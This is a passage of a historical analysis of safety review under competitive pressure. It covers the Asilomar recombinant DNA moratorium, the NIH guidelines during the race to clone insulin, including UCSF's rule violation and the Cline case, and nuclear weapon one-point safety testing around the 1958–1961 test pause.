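Commercial rivalry had barely begun, but some people already saw that recombinant DNA could be profitable. In May 1974 the *New York Times* reported on the frog experiment and suggested that bacteria might one day make insulin. Niels Reimers, who managed technology licensing at Stanford, read the article and persuaded a hesitant Cohen to seek a patent on the basic technique. Cohen submitted the paperwork to the university on June 24, a month before the publication of the Berg letter, which he and Boyer had both signed. Stanford filed the application in November, in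 the middle of the moratorium.

The patent filing did not break the moratorium, since it covered work that Cohen and Boyer had already published. US law gave inventors a year after publication to apply, and the pair's first paper had come out in November 1973, so the timing of the filing isn't evidence that another inventor was close behind.

The patent application created a conflict of interest. Morrow and Robert Helling, who had worked with Cohen and Boyer on the experiments, refused to sign away their claims to be co-inventors. Two weeks before Asilomar, Reimers reported on discussions with Stanford biochemists about how it would look to seek a patent while advising other scientists to "go slow". Cohen said he would not profit personally. Berg disliked the patenting of academic work and, Yi reports, feared that publicity about it could derail the safety discussions. Most researchers in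 the field did not learn of the application until after the meeting, so they debated the rules without knowing that two of the moratorium's signers stood to become the legal inventors of the technique.

Boyer did not co-found the biotechnology company Genentech until April 1976. The moratorium is therefore good evidence that scientists competing for priority can pause to deliberate, but much weaker evidence about companies competing for a market.

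### Criticisms and replies

Baltimore opened the Asilomar meeting by ruling out two subjects, the genetic engineering of humans and the use of the new techniques in weapons. The organizers had considered inviting Ethan Signer, a biologist at the Massachusetts Institute of Technology, but left him out after he proposed to discuss eugenics and who should control the direction of research. Science for the People, a group of activist scientists, sent an open letter asking for the moratorium to continue until the public had a say, but the participants never formally discussed it. They talked almost entirely about how the research should be done. They could still decide that a particular experiment should not happen, but they did not debate what the technology was for.

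Berg and Baltimore replied that the participants had no control over germ warfare and no special competence in ethics. They also thought the participants reached agreement only because they kept to scientific questions. Berg pointed to later conferences on embryonic stem cells, which stalled over when life begins. This is a fair defense of the meeting as a way to write laboratory rules, but it means someone else had to deal with the dangers the meeting excluded. The meeting's plasmid panel had warned that military use was perhaps the greatest potential hazard and urged a treaty to ban it. The Soviet Union, which sent scientists to Asilomar, later used recombinant DNA in a secret weapons program. In February 2025, a fiftieth-anniversary meeting at Asilomar included biological weapons on its agenda.

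Another objection is that the scientists were judging their own field. Blue and Hogan (2024), in *Getting democracy wrong*, argue that meetings on this model let the developers of a technology set the terms of regulation and leave the public to react. Berg, Watson and Singer all noticed at the time that scientists saw risks in other people's experiments but not in their own. Pollack admitted that he was free to worry about tumor viruses in bacteria because his own career didn't depend on the technique.

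Berg replied that the scientists won public trust because they raised the alarm about their own work, and he credited the journalists at the meeting with keeping it from looking secretive. The moratorium is also a counterexample to the prediction that review works only when reviewers are independent of the schedule, because some of the signers wanted to do the experiments and still deferred them. But larger commercial stakes might have compromised their independence. Blue and Hogan report that when many of the organizers met again 25 years later with ethicists, lawyers and historians, the participants concluded that the model no longer fitted, because commercial interests had created conflicts that undermined self-regulation and opinions about biotechnology had become too polarized for consensus.

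The last major criticism is that the danger never existed. Berg wrote in 2004 that scientists had done hundreds of millions of recombinant DNA experiments without a documented hazard to public health. Watson came to see the effort as a mistake. Some reasons for doubt were available at the time. In September 1974 the Harvard bacteriologist Bernard Davis wrote to Berg that bacteria in the gut must be picking up foreign DNA constantly, and that if the new combinations had any advantage in nature they would already be common. Berg conceded that the scientists had overestimated the risks, but argued that caution was sensible when they had no data. Grace found no strong evidence either way on whether the scientists should have known better.

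The precautions also might not have worked against a real danger. Researchers designed the weakened bacteria to depend on nutrients they would not find outside the laboratory. George Church, a Harvard geneticist, told Grace that his group later found in tests that such strains could survive on what leaked from broken wild *E. coli*, which are plentiful in guts and sewers.

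## Laboratory safety rules during the race to clone insulin

By June 1976, when the NIH issued full safety guidelines, some molecular biologists were competing for money as well as credit for being first. Two university teams and a new company, Genentech, were trying to make bacteria produce insulin. The guidelines determined which DNA each team could use, in what kind of laboratory, and how soon.

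### What the guidelines required

The guidelines kept Asilomar's plan of matching each type of experiment to a level of containment. They named the four kinds of laboratory P1 to P4. P2 laboratories limited access during experiments, and P3 laboratories also controlled airflow to keep microbes from drifting out. Stern (1995), in *Incentives and Focus in University and Industrial Research*, compares P4 to a military biological-warfare laboratory.

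The guidelines also set grades of biological containment for the bacteria and the vector, the piece of DNA (usually a plasmid) that carries a foreign gene into them. The lowest grade, EK1, allowed the standard laboratory strain of *E. coli*. EK2 required a combination of bacteria and vector so weak that no more than one bacterium in 100 million should survive outside the laboratory, and EK3 required animal tests to confirm this. To clone rat genes, a team needed a P3 laboratory and EK2 bacteria. To clone genes taken from human cells, it needed, in practice, a P4 laboratory, and very few existed.

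Every institution that took NIH money had to set up a biosafety committee, which certified to the NIH each year that it had reviewed the laboratories, procedures and staff training. The scientist in charge of a project had to report any safety problem in writing to this committee and to the NIH.

The Recombinant DNA Advisory Committee (RAC), a panel of outside experts that met about every three months, had to approve each new vector. The NIH director then had to certify it before anyone under the guidelines could use it. In January 1977 scientists had only two certified vectors for mammalian DNA.

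The NIH could enforce these rules by withholding grants, but it had little capacity to catch violators. Cook-Deegan's *Do Research Moratoria Work?*, a 1997 history written for a federal bioethics commission, reports that the office in charge of the guidelines described itself as "desperately understaffed".

### What each team stood to gain

At the time, people with diabetes injected insulin from pigs and cattle, which often caused allergic reactions. Bacteria carrying the human insulin gene could supply human insulin instead.

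William Rutter and Howard Goodman combined their laboratories at the University of California, San Francisco (UCSF) to work on the insulin gene, while Walter Gilbert led a group at Harvard with the same aim. Both teams wanted to learn how cells control genes, and whoever isolated the insulin gene first would get the scientific credit. Rutter told Stern that "it certainly was a race between Wally Gilbert and myself". Money was also at stake, since UCSF's inventors were entitled to half the net profits from their patents.

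Genentech had more at risk. Boyer, whose UCSF laboratory built the vectors that everyone wanted, had founded it with the venture capitalist Robert Swanson. Its first outside investment was $100,000, and it had no income. It could sell the process to Eli Lilly, a large drug company, if it produced insulin, but it would probably go bankrupt if it failed.

Stern argues that for most of the time this was not a three-way race, because the universities wanted a scientific result and Genentech wanted a product. All three teams pursued human insulin with company money only in the summer of 1978. But Swanson kept invoking Gilbert's name to push Genentech's scientists. Each team therefore had a rival it took seriously, although not always the same one.

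### The Cambridge review board

Harvard, where Gilbert worked, faced an extra layer of review. In July 1976 the city council of Cambridge, Massachusetts, suspended the more hazardous kinds of recombinant DNA research until residents were satisfied that it was safe. The mayor, Alfred Vellucci, was a fierce critic of the research.

The city appointed a group of residents, the Cambridge Experimentation Review Board, to investigate. The members included nurses, a physician, a structural engineer and a former mayor, and none of them worked with recombinant DNA. They spent about four months questioning scientists on both sides of the dispute. In January 1977 they unanimously recommended that the research go ahead under the NIH guidelines with additional local safeguards, and the council lifted the ban a few weeks later.

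The board is good evidence against the strong claim that racing makes deliberation impossible. Its members had time, heard from experts who disagreed, and did not answer to anyone trying to clone a gene. The research had stopped while they judged it. They considered whether it was safe enough for the city, a narrower question than whether anyone should do it, but they could have recommended that the ban continue.

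The ban restricted only some of the competitors, because researchers in San Francisco could carry on. It is hard to say how much this hurt the Harvard group, since Stern attributes its slow progress to other problems. Forrest Fuller, the graduate student responsible for getting the gene into bacteria, had to practice on a different gene because his colleagues could not yet supply the one for rat insulin. Gilbert made him leave at the end of 1977, about ten months after the ban ended.

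### How UCSF broke the rules

The UCSF team was waiting for a better vector. Two researchers in Boyer's laboratory, Francisco Bolivar and Raymond Rodriguez, had designed a plasmid called pBR322 that made cloning much easier. They also thought it was less likely than older plasmids to pass between bacteria. In December 1976, Boyer asked the NIH to approve it.

The RAC met from January 15 to 17, 1977, and gave pBR322 provisional approval, but wanted more safety data before the director certified it. Boyer, who was at a conference in Miami, called Rodriguez with the news, and Rodriguez called Axel Ullrich, a German researcher in Goodman's laboratory. Ullrich had been in the United States for six months and later said he had not known that approval and certification were different. He told Rutter he planned to start, and Rutter agreed without checking.

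The mistake is plausible. Mary Betlach, Boyer's technician, recalled in *Early Cloning and Recombinant DNA Technology at Herbert W. Boyer's UCSF Laboratory* (Betlach, 2002) that she understood the two steps, but was often busy when people telephoned and just told them the plasmid had been approved. Peter Seeburg, another researcher in Goodman's laboratory, also used the plasmid too early, to clone the gene for rat growth hormone.

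What happened next is harder to excuse:

- **February 4:** Ullrich and others learned at a laboratory meeting that the NIH had not certified pBR322. They made no new clones, but they kept growing and examining the ones they had.
- **March 1:** An NIH official told Goodman at a conference in Utah that nobody could use the plasmid yet.
- **March 2:** Ullrich confirmed that he had the rat insulin gene. It was the first mammalian gene of medical use that anyone had put into bacteria.
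- **March 19:** Ullrich destroyed the bacteria, according to the official account, after Rutter had spoken informally with the deputy director of the NIH, DeWitt Stetten.
- **April 18:** The NIH certified an older plasmid, pMB9, and Ullrich reportedly repeated the experiment with it.
- **May 9:** The team submitted its paper to *Science*. Rutter and Goodman announced the result at a press conference two weeks later and did not mention the violation.

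Rutter and Stetten had decided against a formal report. The university's biosafety committee knew nothing until May, when its chairman heard rumors from a technician, and even in June it did not get a full account. The NIH office responsible for the guidelines apparently found out in September, when Nicholas Wade, a reporter for *Science*, called to ask about it. He published the story on September 30.

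By May, tests at the University of Washington had shown that pBR322 in weakened bacteria was among the safest combinations available, and the NIH certified it on July 7, almost six months after the RAC's approval. Cook-Deegan concludes that the forbidden experiments were safer than the permitted ones. The guidelines thus pushed UCSF toward the less safe vector for a few months, because they favored vectors that already had test results. However, nobody had the results for pBR322 in January, and a rule that let scientists use any vector they expected to be safe would hardly have restricted them.

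The review was also poorly suited to the pace of the race. The committee met every three months, while Cook-Deegan describes the scientists as competing day by day and hour by hour. Wade reported that UCSF knew Harvard had a better source of genetic material, so waiting for the next decision could have seemed a serious disadvantage.

### Doubts about the official account

The university and the NIH investigated in late 1977 and took no further action, although the university's committee found "no satisfactory explanation" for the work done after February 4. The question came up again when the University of California sued Eli Lilly over its insulin patents. In December 1995 a federal district court in Indiana rejected much of the official account (Cook-Deegan reprints part of the decision).

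The judge concluded that UCSF had published data from the forbidden clones and attributed them to the permitted plasmid. Gilbert, a former competitor who was now an expert witness for Lilly, had compared the published DNA fragments with those recorded in notes from the earlier work. The fragments started and stopped at the same places, and he thought a second experiment would be unlikely to reproduce three of the four. Even Ullrich and the university's own expert agreed that chance was very unlikely to explain the match for one of those fragments.

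The judge also relied on identical letters that Rutter and Goodman had exchanged by registered mail in March 1977, in which they said they had kept the purified DNA. Both men testified that they later destroyed it, but the judge did not believe them. Betlach's recollections offer some support for the official account. She thought the experiment was quick to repeat, and that Ullrich had the materials and worked day and night.

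Rutter told a Senate subcommittee in November 1977 that commercial interests had not driven the use of the plasmid. Goodman's notes show that he contacted Lilly a week after Ullrich confirmed the result, and Genentech three days after that. After a call to Genentech on March 15, he wrote, "Lay low. Not approved. Can't apply for patent yet." This is strong evidence that money influenced how the team handled the violation after learning of it, though it doesn't show that money caused the original mistake.

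An appeals court reversed part of the ruling in July 1997. Lourie (1997), in *The Regents of the University of California v. Eli Lilly and Company*, held that misnaming the plasmid did not make the patents unenforceable, because the method worked with either plasmid and the choice would not have mattered to a patent examiner. But he accepted that pBR322 "appears to have been used", so the reversal did not support the official account.

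The district judge had written that nobody could know whether UCSF would still have been first to apply for a patent if it had obeyed the rules. Lourie called the idea that it might have lost its place "unfounded speculation". UCSF seems to have broken the rules to protect its lead, but the other teams' progress suggests that the lead was larger than UCSF realized. If it had waited until July 7 to use pBR322, it could still have cloned the gene that summer. Gilbert's group at Harvard did not succeed with rat insulin until 1978, after he had replaced Fuller with a more experienced scientist.

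The episode fits the prediction that review fails when reviewers answer to people who want to finish first. Rutter chaired his department, supervised the work and decided with Stetten what to disclose, while the people responsible for safety checks heard about it last. Secrecy also had an advantage for the whole field, because Congress was considering bills to regulate recombinant DNA in the spring of 1977, and Cook-Deegan thinks news of a violation then might have led to a stricter law.

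Another scientist, Charles Thomas of Harvard Medical School, was penalized more heavily for a lesser breach. He had helped write the guidelines but publicly called the dangers imaginary. When an environmental group discovered that the NIH had no formal agreement on file for his experiments, the NIH suspended his recombinant DNA grants for five months. Investigators found that he had followed the safety rules throughout and that the agreement was missing because of bureaucratic confusion. The NIH could therefore seriously delay a competitor, but the delay depended on who got caught and when, and had little to do with how serious the breach was.

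### A gene made from chemicals

The rules had their greatest effect when the teams moved from rat insulin to human insulin. UCSF and Harvard both copied genes by extracting messenger RNA, which carries a gene's instructions to the cell's protein-making machinery, from living cells and using an enzyme to make DNA from it. If the RNA came from human cells, the rules required a P4 laboratory.

Genentech instead hired chemists at the City of Hope medical center near Los Angeles to build the gene from its chemical units. Biologists already knew insulin's amino acid sequence, so the chemists could work out a DNA sequence that would produce it. Keiichi Itakura had cut the time needed to make a gene from years to weeks. The team tested the method on somatostatin, a simpler human hormone, and got bacteria to make it by August 1977.

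Accounts differ on the legal status of these synthetic genes. Stern writes that the guidelines did not cover them. Daniel Yansura, who joined Genentech in 1978, recalled in *Senior Scientist at Genentech* (Yansura, 2002) that they counted as non-human, partly because the chemists had used a different DNA sequence from the natural gene's and left out sections of it. He found this rather absurd, since the gene still produced a human protein. But Stern and Yansura agree that Genentech did not need a P4 laboratory. Its scientists did their cloning in a leased warehouse in South San Francisco.

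Treating the two kinds of gene differently made some sense. DNA copied from human tissue might carry an unknown gene or virus, whereas the chemists knew every unit in a synthetic gene. But if the worry was that insulin-producing bacteria might settle in someone's gut, the gene's origin made no difference.

The university teams had to leave the country. Gilbert and three colleagues arranged a month at Porton Down, a British military research center with a high-containment laboratory. Biogen, a new biotechnology company that Gilbert advised, paid for the trip. After a good deal of work there, they discovered that their source material had been contaminated during preparations for the journey, and they had too little time left to start again. Lilly sent Ullrich to a facility in France, where the containment rules were slightly looser, but his material was contaminated on the way and he failed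 too.

Genentech's team got bacteria to make human insulin on August 24, 1978. Genentech then signed a royalty agreement with Lilly, which was selling the insulin by 1983.

### Did the rules change who won?

The P4 requirement hurt Harvard. One mistake at Porton Down used up the whole visit, whereas in its own laboratory the group could have thrown out the contaminated material and tried again the following week. Stern thinks a successful trip might have produced insulin at roughly the same time as Genentech did.

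However, he doubts that this would have won Harvard the market. Gilbert took up human insulin seriously only when Genentech was nearly finished. He had not designed his method to produce large amounts of insulin, and he had no reliable way to harvest it from the bacteria, a problem Genentech had already solved. The rules probably turned a narrow scientific defeat for Harvard into a wide one without changing who won the market.

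The guidelines may have influenced the result earlier, through the choice of method. Stern lists the wish to avoid expensive regulation among the main features of Genentech's strategy. But the company had other reasons to prefer synthesis. It was fast, and the only thing lost was biological information that Genentech did not need. Rutter's team wanted that information, so it would have had little reason to switch to synthesis even under identical rules. Nobody can separate these motives well enough to say how the race would have gone without the guidelines.

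Though the safety rules had no commercial purpose, they helped to increase commercial pressure in the field by encouraging university scientists to deal with companies. Both teams sought private money in 1978 partly because companies could get them into laboratories where human DNA was allowed.

The insulin race only partly supports the prediction that competitors accept delay when their rivals face it too. UCSF and Harvard followed the P4 rule, at considerable expense, while Genentech, their most advanced competitor, was not subject to it. But the rule applied equally to UCSF and Harvard, and they did not see Genentech as their main rival until very late.

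### Companies outside the rules

The guidelines bound only institutions that received federal money, so a private company could legally have ignored them. Cook-Deegan found that privately funded researchers generally followed them anyway. Genentech and Lilly also voluntarily submitted proposals for large-scale production to the RAC, which led its members to debate whether to hold closed sessions to protect trade secrets. *Human insulin from recombinant DNA technology* (*Science*, 1983) reports that work on the product began before there were federal guidelines for large-scale production.

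Fear of legislation explains much of this cooperation. Members of Congress introduced sixteen bills on recombinant DNA over a few years, and Fredrickson, as NIH director, reminded scientists who disliked the RAC of what Congress was considering. A flagrant violation by one company could have led to legislation that bound them all. Compliance was also fairly easy for Genentech while it worked with synthetic genes, so its record is little evidence of whether a company would voluntarily accept a rule that might make it lose the race.

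Research on in vitro fertilization shows how funding rules can fail. The US government refused to fund this research for most of the period after the mid-1970s. Private clinics continued it with patients' fees and donations, and a congressional research office concluded in 1988 that the government had given up its most direct means of influencing the work. Scientists who accepted the recombinant DNA guidelines could still do most of their experiments, but the government, by refusing funding, offered fertility researchers nothing in return for accepting oversight.

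### The Cline case

In 1980 Martin Cline, a physician at the University of California, Los Angeles (UCLA), deliberately broke the guidelines. He wanted to be the first to treat an inherited disease by giving patients new genes, and had applied to UCLA in May 1979. The committee for experiments on people and the biosafety committee, which handled recombinant DNA, each left the matter to the other at first. Cline then promised to cut the DNA into fragments so that it would no longer count as recombinant. This took the biosafety committee out of the process, but cutting the DNA arguably made the treatment riskier and less likely to work.

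Cline also resisted outside review because he wanted to keep his ideas from competitors. UCLA let him reject direct rivals as reviewers, but the four consultants it chose still judged the experiment premature. In July 1980, before UCLA had ruled on his application, he treated a woman in Israel and a teenager in Italy, both of whom had thalassemia, a serious blood disease. He had told both patients that he would not use recombinant DNA, but he did. UCLA rejected his application the day after he finished in Italy.

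Rumors spread among blood specialists, and the *Los Angeles Times* broke the story in October. Cline resigned as head of his department and lost several grants. For three years he had to attach the investigators' report to relevant grant applications. Other treatments kept both patients alive for more than a decade.

Unlike Harvard's scientists, who had gone abroad to comply with a rule, Cline went abroad to escape one. UCLA's reviewers had enough time and information to reach the right answer, and they held to it against a powerful colleague, but they could not stop him from leaving the country. The penalty came afterwards and damaged mainly his reputation, which Cook-Deegan considers fitting for someone who seems to have been seeking fame. It may have deterred others, but it did nothing for the two patients. The NIH later extended the RAC's role to gene therapy, so that national experts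 reviewed such proposals in public and a university committee no longer had to face a prominent colleague alone.

### How much time the rules cost

The NIH relaxed the guidelines as evidence accumulated that the research was safe. By early 1979 even Maxine Singer, who had helped start the debate, complained that the RAC was becoming "ponderous". LeRoy Walters, an ethicist who served three terms on the RAC, suggests in the foreword to Fredrickson's memoir that the original rules were less of a problem than the lack of a clear procedure for changing them, which made every proposed revision look like a breach. In 1980 and 1981, some of the scientists who had organized Asilomar wanted to make the guidelines voluntary. The NIH refused but loosened them further, and by about 1982 it had handed most of the remaining oversight to local committees.

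Review therefore shrank while commercial competition grew, as the weak claim that racing limits deliberation would predict. But the hazard also looked much smaller by then, which would have justified relaxing the rules even without a race. Cook-Deegan cites both better evidence of safety and excitement over the first cloned genes as reasons Congress lost interest in regulation, and their effects are hard to separate.

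Walters estimates that Asilomar and the RAC together delayed the field by two or three years at most. He gives no calculation, and as a long-serving member of the committee he had some reason to consider the delay small. The insulin work provides a rough check on his estimate. Genentech succeeded 26 months after the NIH issued the guidelines, although the president of Cetus, an older biotechnology company, had predicted in 1977 that insulin from bacteria was at least five years away. The university teams, which needed natural human DNA, waited longer. Ullrich had the rat insulin gene in March 1977, but scientists did not isolate and sequence the full human gene until late 1979. Scientific difficulties unrelated to the rules took up some of those two and a half years, so the P4 requirement probably delayed the university teams by less than Walters's upper estimate of three years.

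Administering the rules also took time. Fredrickson, who ran the entire NIH, estimated that recombinant DNA took up at least half of his working time from 1976 to 1978.

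## Safety standards for nuclear weapons and the test pause of 1958 to 1961

During the Cold War, American engineers were under pressure to design nuclear weapons quickly while also keeping them from exploding by accident. Over time they came to judge each design against the largest chance of an accidental nuclear explosion that they would accept. A group of residents like the Cambridge review board could not have done this job, because the designs were secret. The people who did it worked inside the weapons program and wanted the weapons built.

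### Why sealed weapons were harder to protect

Early American bombs were hard to set off by accident because part of the nuclear material was usually kept in a separate capsule, which the crew put into the bomb during the flight to the target. If the aircraft crashed before then, the bomb's conventional explosive could go off without causing a nuclear explosion. Plummer and Greenwood (1998), in *The History of Nuclear Weapon Safety Devices*, call this the ultimate in nuclear detonation safety, since the weapon didn't physically exist until someone assembled it.

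The arms race made this arrangement impractical. American planners feared a surprise attack and wanted weapons that crews could use immediately, and nobody could insert a capsule into a missile warhead in flight. From 1957, designers sealed the nuclear material permanently inside the explosive. *The Enhanced Nuclear Detonation Safety Theme* (Wolfgang, 2012) adds that capsules had been hard to track and had exposed workers to more radiation. But a sealed weapon contained everything it needed for a nuclear explosion at all times, even on a bomber waiting beside a runway, so its safety depended on how it would behave in a crash or a fire.

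Sandia National Laboratories' *Always/Never*, a documentary by the laboratory that designs the non-nuclear parts of American weapons, is named for two requirements. A weapon must always work when the president orders its use, and it must never explode otherwise. These requirements conflict because a device that blocks the firing signal is one more part that can fail when the order comes. Stevens (2001), in *The Origins and Evolution of S2C at Sandia National Laboratories*, gives an example from his years as a Sandia engineer. A physicist at the Livermore weapons laboratory hurriedly designed an early mechanical safety device. Its sliding metal parts became too stiff for its motor to move in the weapon's oxygen-free interior, and routine checks later found that the weapon would fail. The repair was expensive, and the Navy held it against the engineers for some time.

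Bruce Blair, a former missile launch officer, thought that in practice the United States leaned much more strongly toward "always" for much of the Cold War. Burr (2014) reports this view in *Newly Released Sandia Labs Film Presents Story of U.S. Nuclear Weapons Safety* and notes that the film left out most of Blair's examples.

Even the most hurried programs included some safety review. In January 1958, three months after the Soviet Union launched Sputnik, an Air Force study group examined a warhead for the first American long-range missiles. It noted that a knowledgeable person with access could set the warhead off on the ground, and proposed to rely on guards. Bob Peurifoy, who supervised Stevens, the project engineer, wanted protection inside the warhead as well, so he added switches that would stay open until they sensed the forces of flight. An Army officer objected that the switches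 might interfere with other equipment as the warhead fell back through the atmosphere. The engineers had no time in the schedule to argue, so they turned the switches around to respond to the launch instead. By August 1959 the Air Force had kits to modify its warheads, but the Army never accepted that the switches were needed.

### What one-point safety requires

In the weapons discussed here, conventional explosive detonates at several points almost simultaneously and compresses the nuclear material. An accident is more likely to set off the explosive at a single point. A weapon is one-point safe if a detonation that starts at any single point releases no significant nuclear energy. American officials set the limit at the energy of four pounds of TNT. A one-point-safe weapon can still scatter plutonium, which is radioactive and toxic, over a wide area.

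In the 1950s nobody could reliably calculate whether a design was one-point safe. The only way to find out was to set off the explosive at one point in a nuclear test and measure what happened. *Hydronuclear Experiments* (Thorn and Westervelt, 1987), the main account of this episode, reports that Los Alamos conducted 29 tests of new designs in its 1955, 1956 and 1957 series, and that more than a third of them were safety tests. Both authors worked at Los Alamos, the New Mexico laboratory that designed the first atomic bombs.

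By 1958 President Eisenhower was under growing diplomatic pressure to stop testing. The U.S. Department of State's *Memorandum of Conversation Between President Eisenhower and Secretary of State Dulles* (1958) records that in July he was inclined to let the Atomic Energy Commission, the civilian agency in charge of the weapons laboratories, expand the current test series to include any tests it really needed. On August 22 he announced that the United States would suspend testing for a year from October 31 while it negotiated a test ban.

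In the ten weeks they had, the laboratories devoted almost all of a final test series in Nevada to one-point safety. Some designs seemed safe and others did not, and the designers could not explain the difference. The United States still produced and deployed some of the designs that had apparently passed.

### What Los Alamos found when testing stopped

The Soviet Union had agreed to negotiate but not to stop testing, and it kept testing until November 3. After that, neither country tested for almost three years. People at the time called this a moratorium, although the condition for ending it was vague. Eisenhower had said only that he might renew the suspension each year, depending on progress in other areas.

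With no tests to prepare, designers at Los Alamos went back to the puzzling results from the previous autumn, using both their old methods of calculation and more realistic ones they had recently begun to develop. In June 1959 Robert Osborne and Arthur Sayer, writing for the group that designed the fission parts of the weapons, reported a result "of such a grave nature" that they thought they should not wait to circulate it. A weapon's safety seemed to depend critically on exactly where the explosive was set off, so a design could pass a test at one point and still fail if an accident set off the explosive at another. They warned that several weapons in the stockpile, or about to enter it, might not be one-point safe.

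The warning cast doubt on four weapon systems that had all entered service in 1958. The military immediately halted production in some cases and severely restricted how crews could handle the weapons.

The obvious remedy was to redesign the weapons, but the designers thought they couldn't do this without nuclear tests. They could have added mechanical safety devices, but these were undesirable, and some important weapons had no way to accommodate them. In August 1959 Los Alamos proposed a third approach, a series of experiments with too little nuclear material for a nuclear explosion. The scientists would increase the amount in small steps and stop below an agreed limit on the energy released.

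The laboratory's director, Norris Bradbury, wanted assurance that the experiments were compatible with the pause. He wrote that his staff "must be confident that what they are being asked to do is honest", and that the president had to understand the full implications. Eisenhower decided in September to go ahead. He gave final approval at the end of December, on the understanding that no experiment would release more energy than a pound of explosive and that such experiments did not count as weapon tests.

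The first experiment was on January 12, 1960, and by April 1 the scientists had answered the most urgent questions. Los Alamos eventually did 35 experiments, and Livermore did a smaller number in Nevada. The largest at Los Alamos released as much nuclear energy as four-tenths of a pound of explosive. *Assessment of the Safety of U.S. Nuclear Weapons* (Kidder 1991), a Livermore physicist's report to Congress, gives the same figures.

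The results affected two weapons differently. Los Alamos happened to have tested a safer version of the first at full power before the pause, so the military could modify its existing weapons and change those still in production. The second weapon was about to enter production when the experiments gave discouraging results. The scientists could specify a one-point safe version but could not know how powerful it would be, so the United States delayed the weapon until well after testing resumed in late 1961.

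Eisenhower's ruling that the Los Alamos experiments were not weapon tests was convenient for his government. Two days before the approval reached Los Alamos, he had told the public that "laboratory-type experiments" would continue, but officials did not say what they were. Few people outside Los Alamos noticed them until George Kistiakowsky, Eisenhower's former science adviser, described them in a 1976 memoir. Herbert Scoville, a well-informed opponent of nuclear testing, then agreed that they had not been bomb tests. Still, the public could not judge the question during the pause.

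### Did the pause help or hurt?

Thorn and Westervelt argued against test bans because a country that depends on nuclear weapons can get into serious trouble when it stops testing. They said that only chance had provided a tested replacement for the first weapon. After testing resumed, the second weapon needed a long series of tests before its designers had a version that was both safe and powerful enough. The new tests also revealed problems with other weapons' reliability that the small experiments could not have found. The pause had weakened the laboratory too, because much of its testing staff had moved to other work within a year and it had to assemble a new team for the safety experiments.

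This is good evidence that the pause made the problem harder to fix, but the pause also helped the designers find it. They had deployed the weapons after a round of tests whose results they didn't fully understand, and Thorn and Westervelt themselves say that the designers used the break in testing to study those results in more detail. The designers might have found the flaw anyway, since better methods of calculation were coming, but they would have had less time to look while the tests continued. The deadline also did harm, because it squeezed the last safety tests into a few weeks.

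Kidder wrote that safety problems generally come from a weapon's original design, not from aging, and he estimated in 1991 that 10 to 20 tests would be enough to bring the weapons the United States planned to keep up to modern safety standards. If he was right, a country needs most of its safety tests before it deploys a new design. This supports finishing those tests before a pause begins more than it supports rejecting pauses altogether. Thorn and Westervelt had a stake in the question because they worked for a laboratory whose business included testing, but Kidder also worked for one and reached a milder conclusion.

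American officials disagreed about the pause from early on. The U.S. Department of State's *Arms Control and Disarmament*, a list of archived documents, includes a letter to Eisenhower in which the secretary of defense recommended resuming underground testing, and a similar recommendation from the Atomic Energy Commission's head of military applications. They had some reason for concern, because nobody could be sure of detecting a hidden test. According to the department's *Memorandum of Meeting*, underground explosions in October 1958 had shown that the monitoring system that experts had agreed on that summer was less capable than they had thought. In 1960, according to the department's *Memorandum of Conference With President Eisenhower*, a senior diplomat warned Eisenhower that the Soviet Union might leave the talks, declare its own pause and then "test at will", while the United States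 would have to announce any test.

The Soviet Union openly ended the pause on September 1, 1961, and set off 45 explosions in 65 days, which must have taken long preparation. Ogle (1985), a leading American test scientist, writes in *An Account of the Return to Nuclear Weapons Testing* that the United States was poorly placed to respond because it had dismantled most of its test facilities, which were difficult and expensive to rebuild. President Kennedy complained that the Soviet Union had prepared to test while its diplomats were negotiating. "If they fooled us once, it is their fault," he said, and if it happened again, the fault would be America's.

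The collapse of the test pause resembles the trust dilemma in *The Manhattan Trap*, where each state holds back only while it expects the other to do the same. The United States' one-point safety requirement did not depend on such trust, and it remained in force after the pause ended, whether or not the Soviet Union had a similar rule.

That is evidence against the prediction that competitors accept burdensome review only when their rivals face it too. The events of 1959 also count against the prediction that review survives only when the delay is small compared with the lead, because the military stopped producing some weapons while many American officials still believed in the missile gap. However, the country had plenty of other weapons, so halting a few production lines did not greatly reduce its strength. Another prediction suggests that the warning would come from independent reviewers,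 but it came from Osborne and Sayer, who spoke for the group that had designed the weapons.

The best-supported prediction is that review survives when an accident would hurt the racer itself. The weapons were kept at American and allied bases, where an accident would probably have first killed the crews who handled them.

### Goldsboro, Palomares and Thule

American nuclear weapons were involved in 32 accidents between 1950 and 1980. None caused even a partial nuclear explosion, but several accidents in the 1960s persuaded engineers that the weapons' safety devices were not good enough.

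On January 24, 1961, a B-52 bomber broke up over Goldsboro, North Carolina, after its right wing failed, and two bombs fell out. One came down by parachute with little damage, while the other fell freely and broke apart. Donnell (2011) explains in *A Robust Approach to Nuclear Weapon Safety* that this was so worrying because a bomb falling from a disintegrating aircraft experiences almost the same conditions as one that a crew drops on purpose. A switch that responds to a fall would therefore respond in both cases.

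Reviewers had found the problem before the accident, and Stevens adds that Sandia had already designed a modification that would have improved how the bomb's parts responded. The kits were on their way to the Air Force, which had not yet installed them. The repair became urgent only after the crash, when the military took that type of bomb off duty and kept it in storage until the work was done. Stevens knew of no procedure at the time for checking that the armed services installed safety modifications promptly.

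On January 17, 1966, a B-52 with four nuclear weapons collided with a tanker aircraft while refueling near Palomares, Spain. Searchers recovered one weapon intact on land and another from the sea nearly three months later. When the other two hit the ground, their conventional explosive went off and scattered plutonium. The United States removed about 1,400 tons of soil and vegetation.

According to Thorn and Westervelt, the military had modified this type of weapon because of the experiments at Los Alamos. They estimate that without the change, a significant nuclear explosion at Palomares would have been more than a thousand times as likely. They give only this ratio and do not show how they calculated it. If the modified weapon had a one-in-a-million chance of a nuclear explosion, the older version would have had a chance of more than one in a thousand, so a nuclear explosion would still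 probably not have occurred. Palomares still counts in favor of the review, because the designers had found and removed a specific hazard, and the change mattered in an accident six years later.

Two years after Palomares, on January 21, 1968, a B-52 crashed on the sea ice near Thule, Greenland. A fire destroyed all four of its weapons and spread plutonium over the ice. Workers spent four months removing 237,000 cubic feet of contaminated ice, snow and water.

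Both bombers had been on airborne alert, which meant keeping armed aircraft in the air in case of an attack. The military cut these flights back after Palomares and ended them after Thule. Ending them removed the danger more reliably than any switch could, but by then the military was giving up fairly little. Stevens writes that the flights had become expensive and less important because missiles on land and in submarines had taken over the most urgent targets.

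### The Walske criteria

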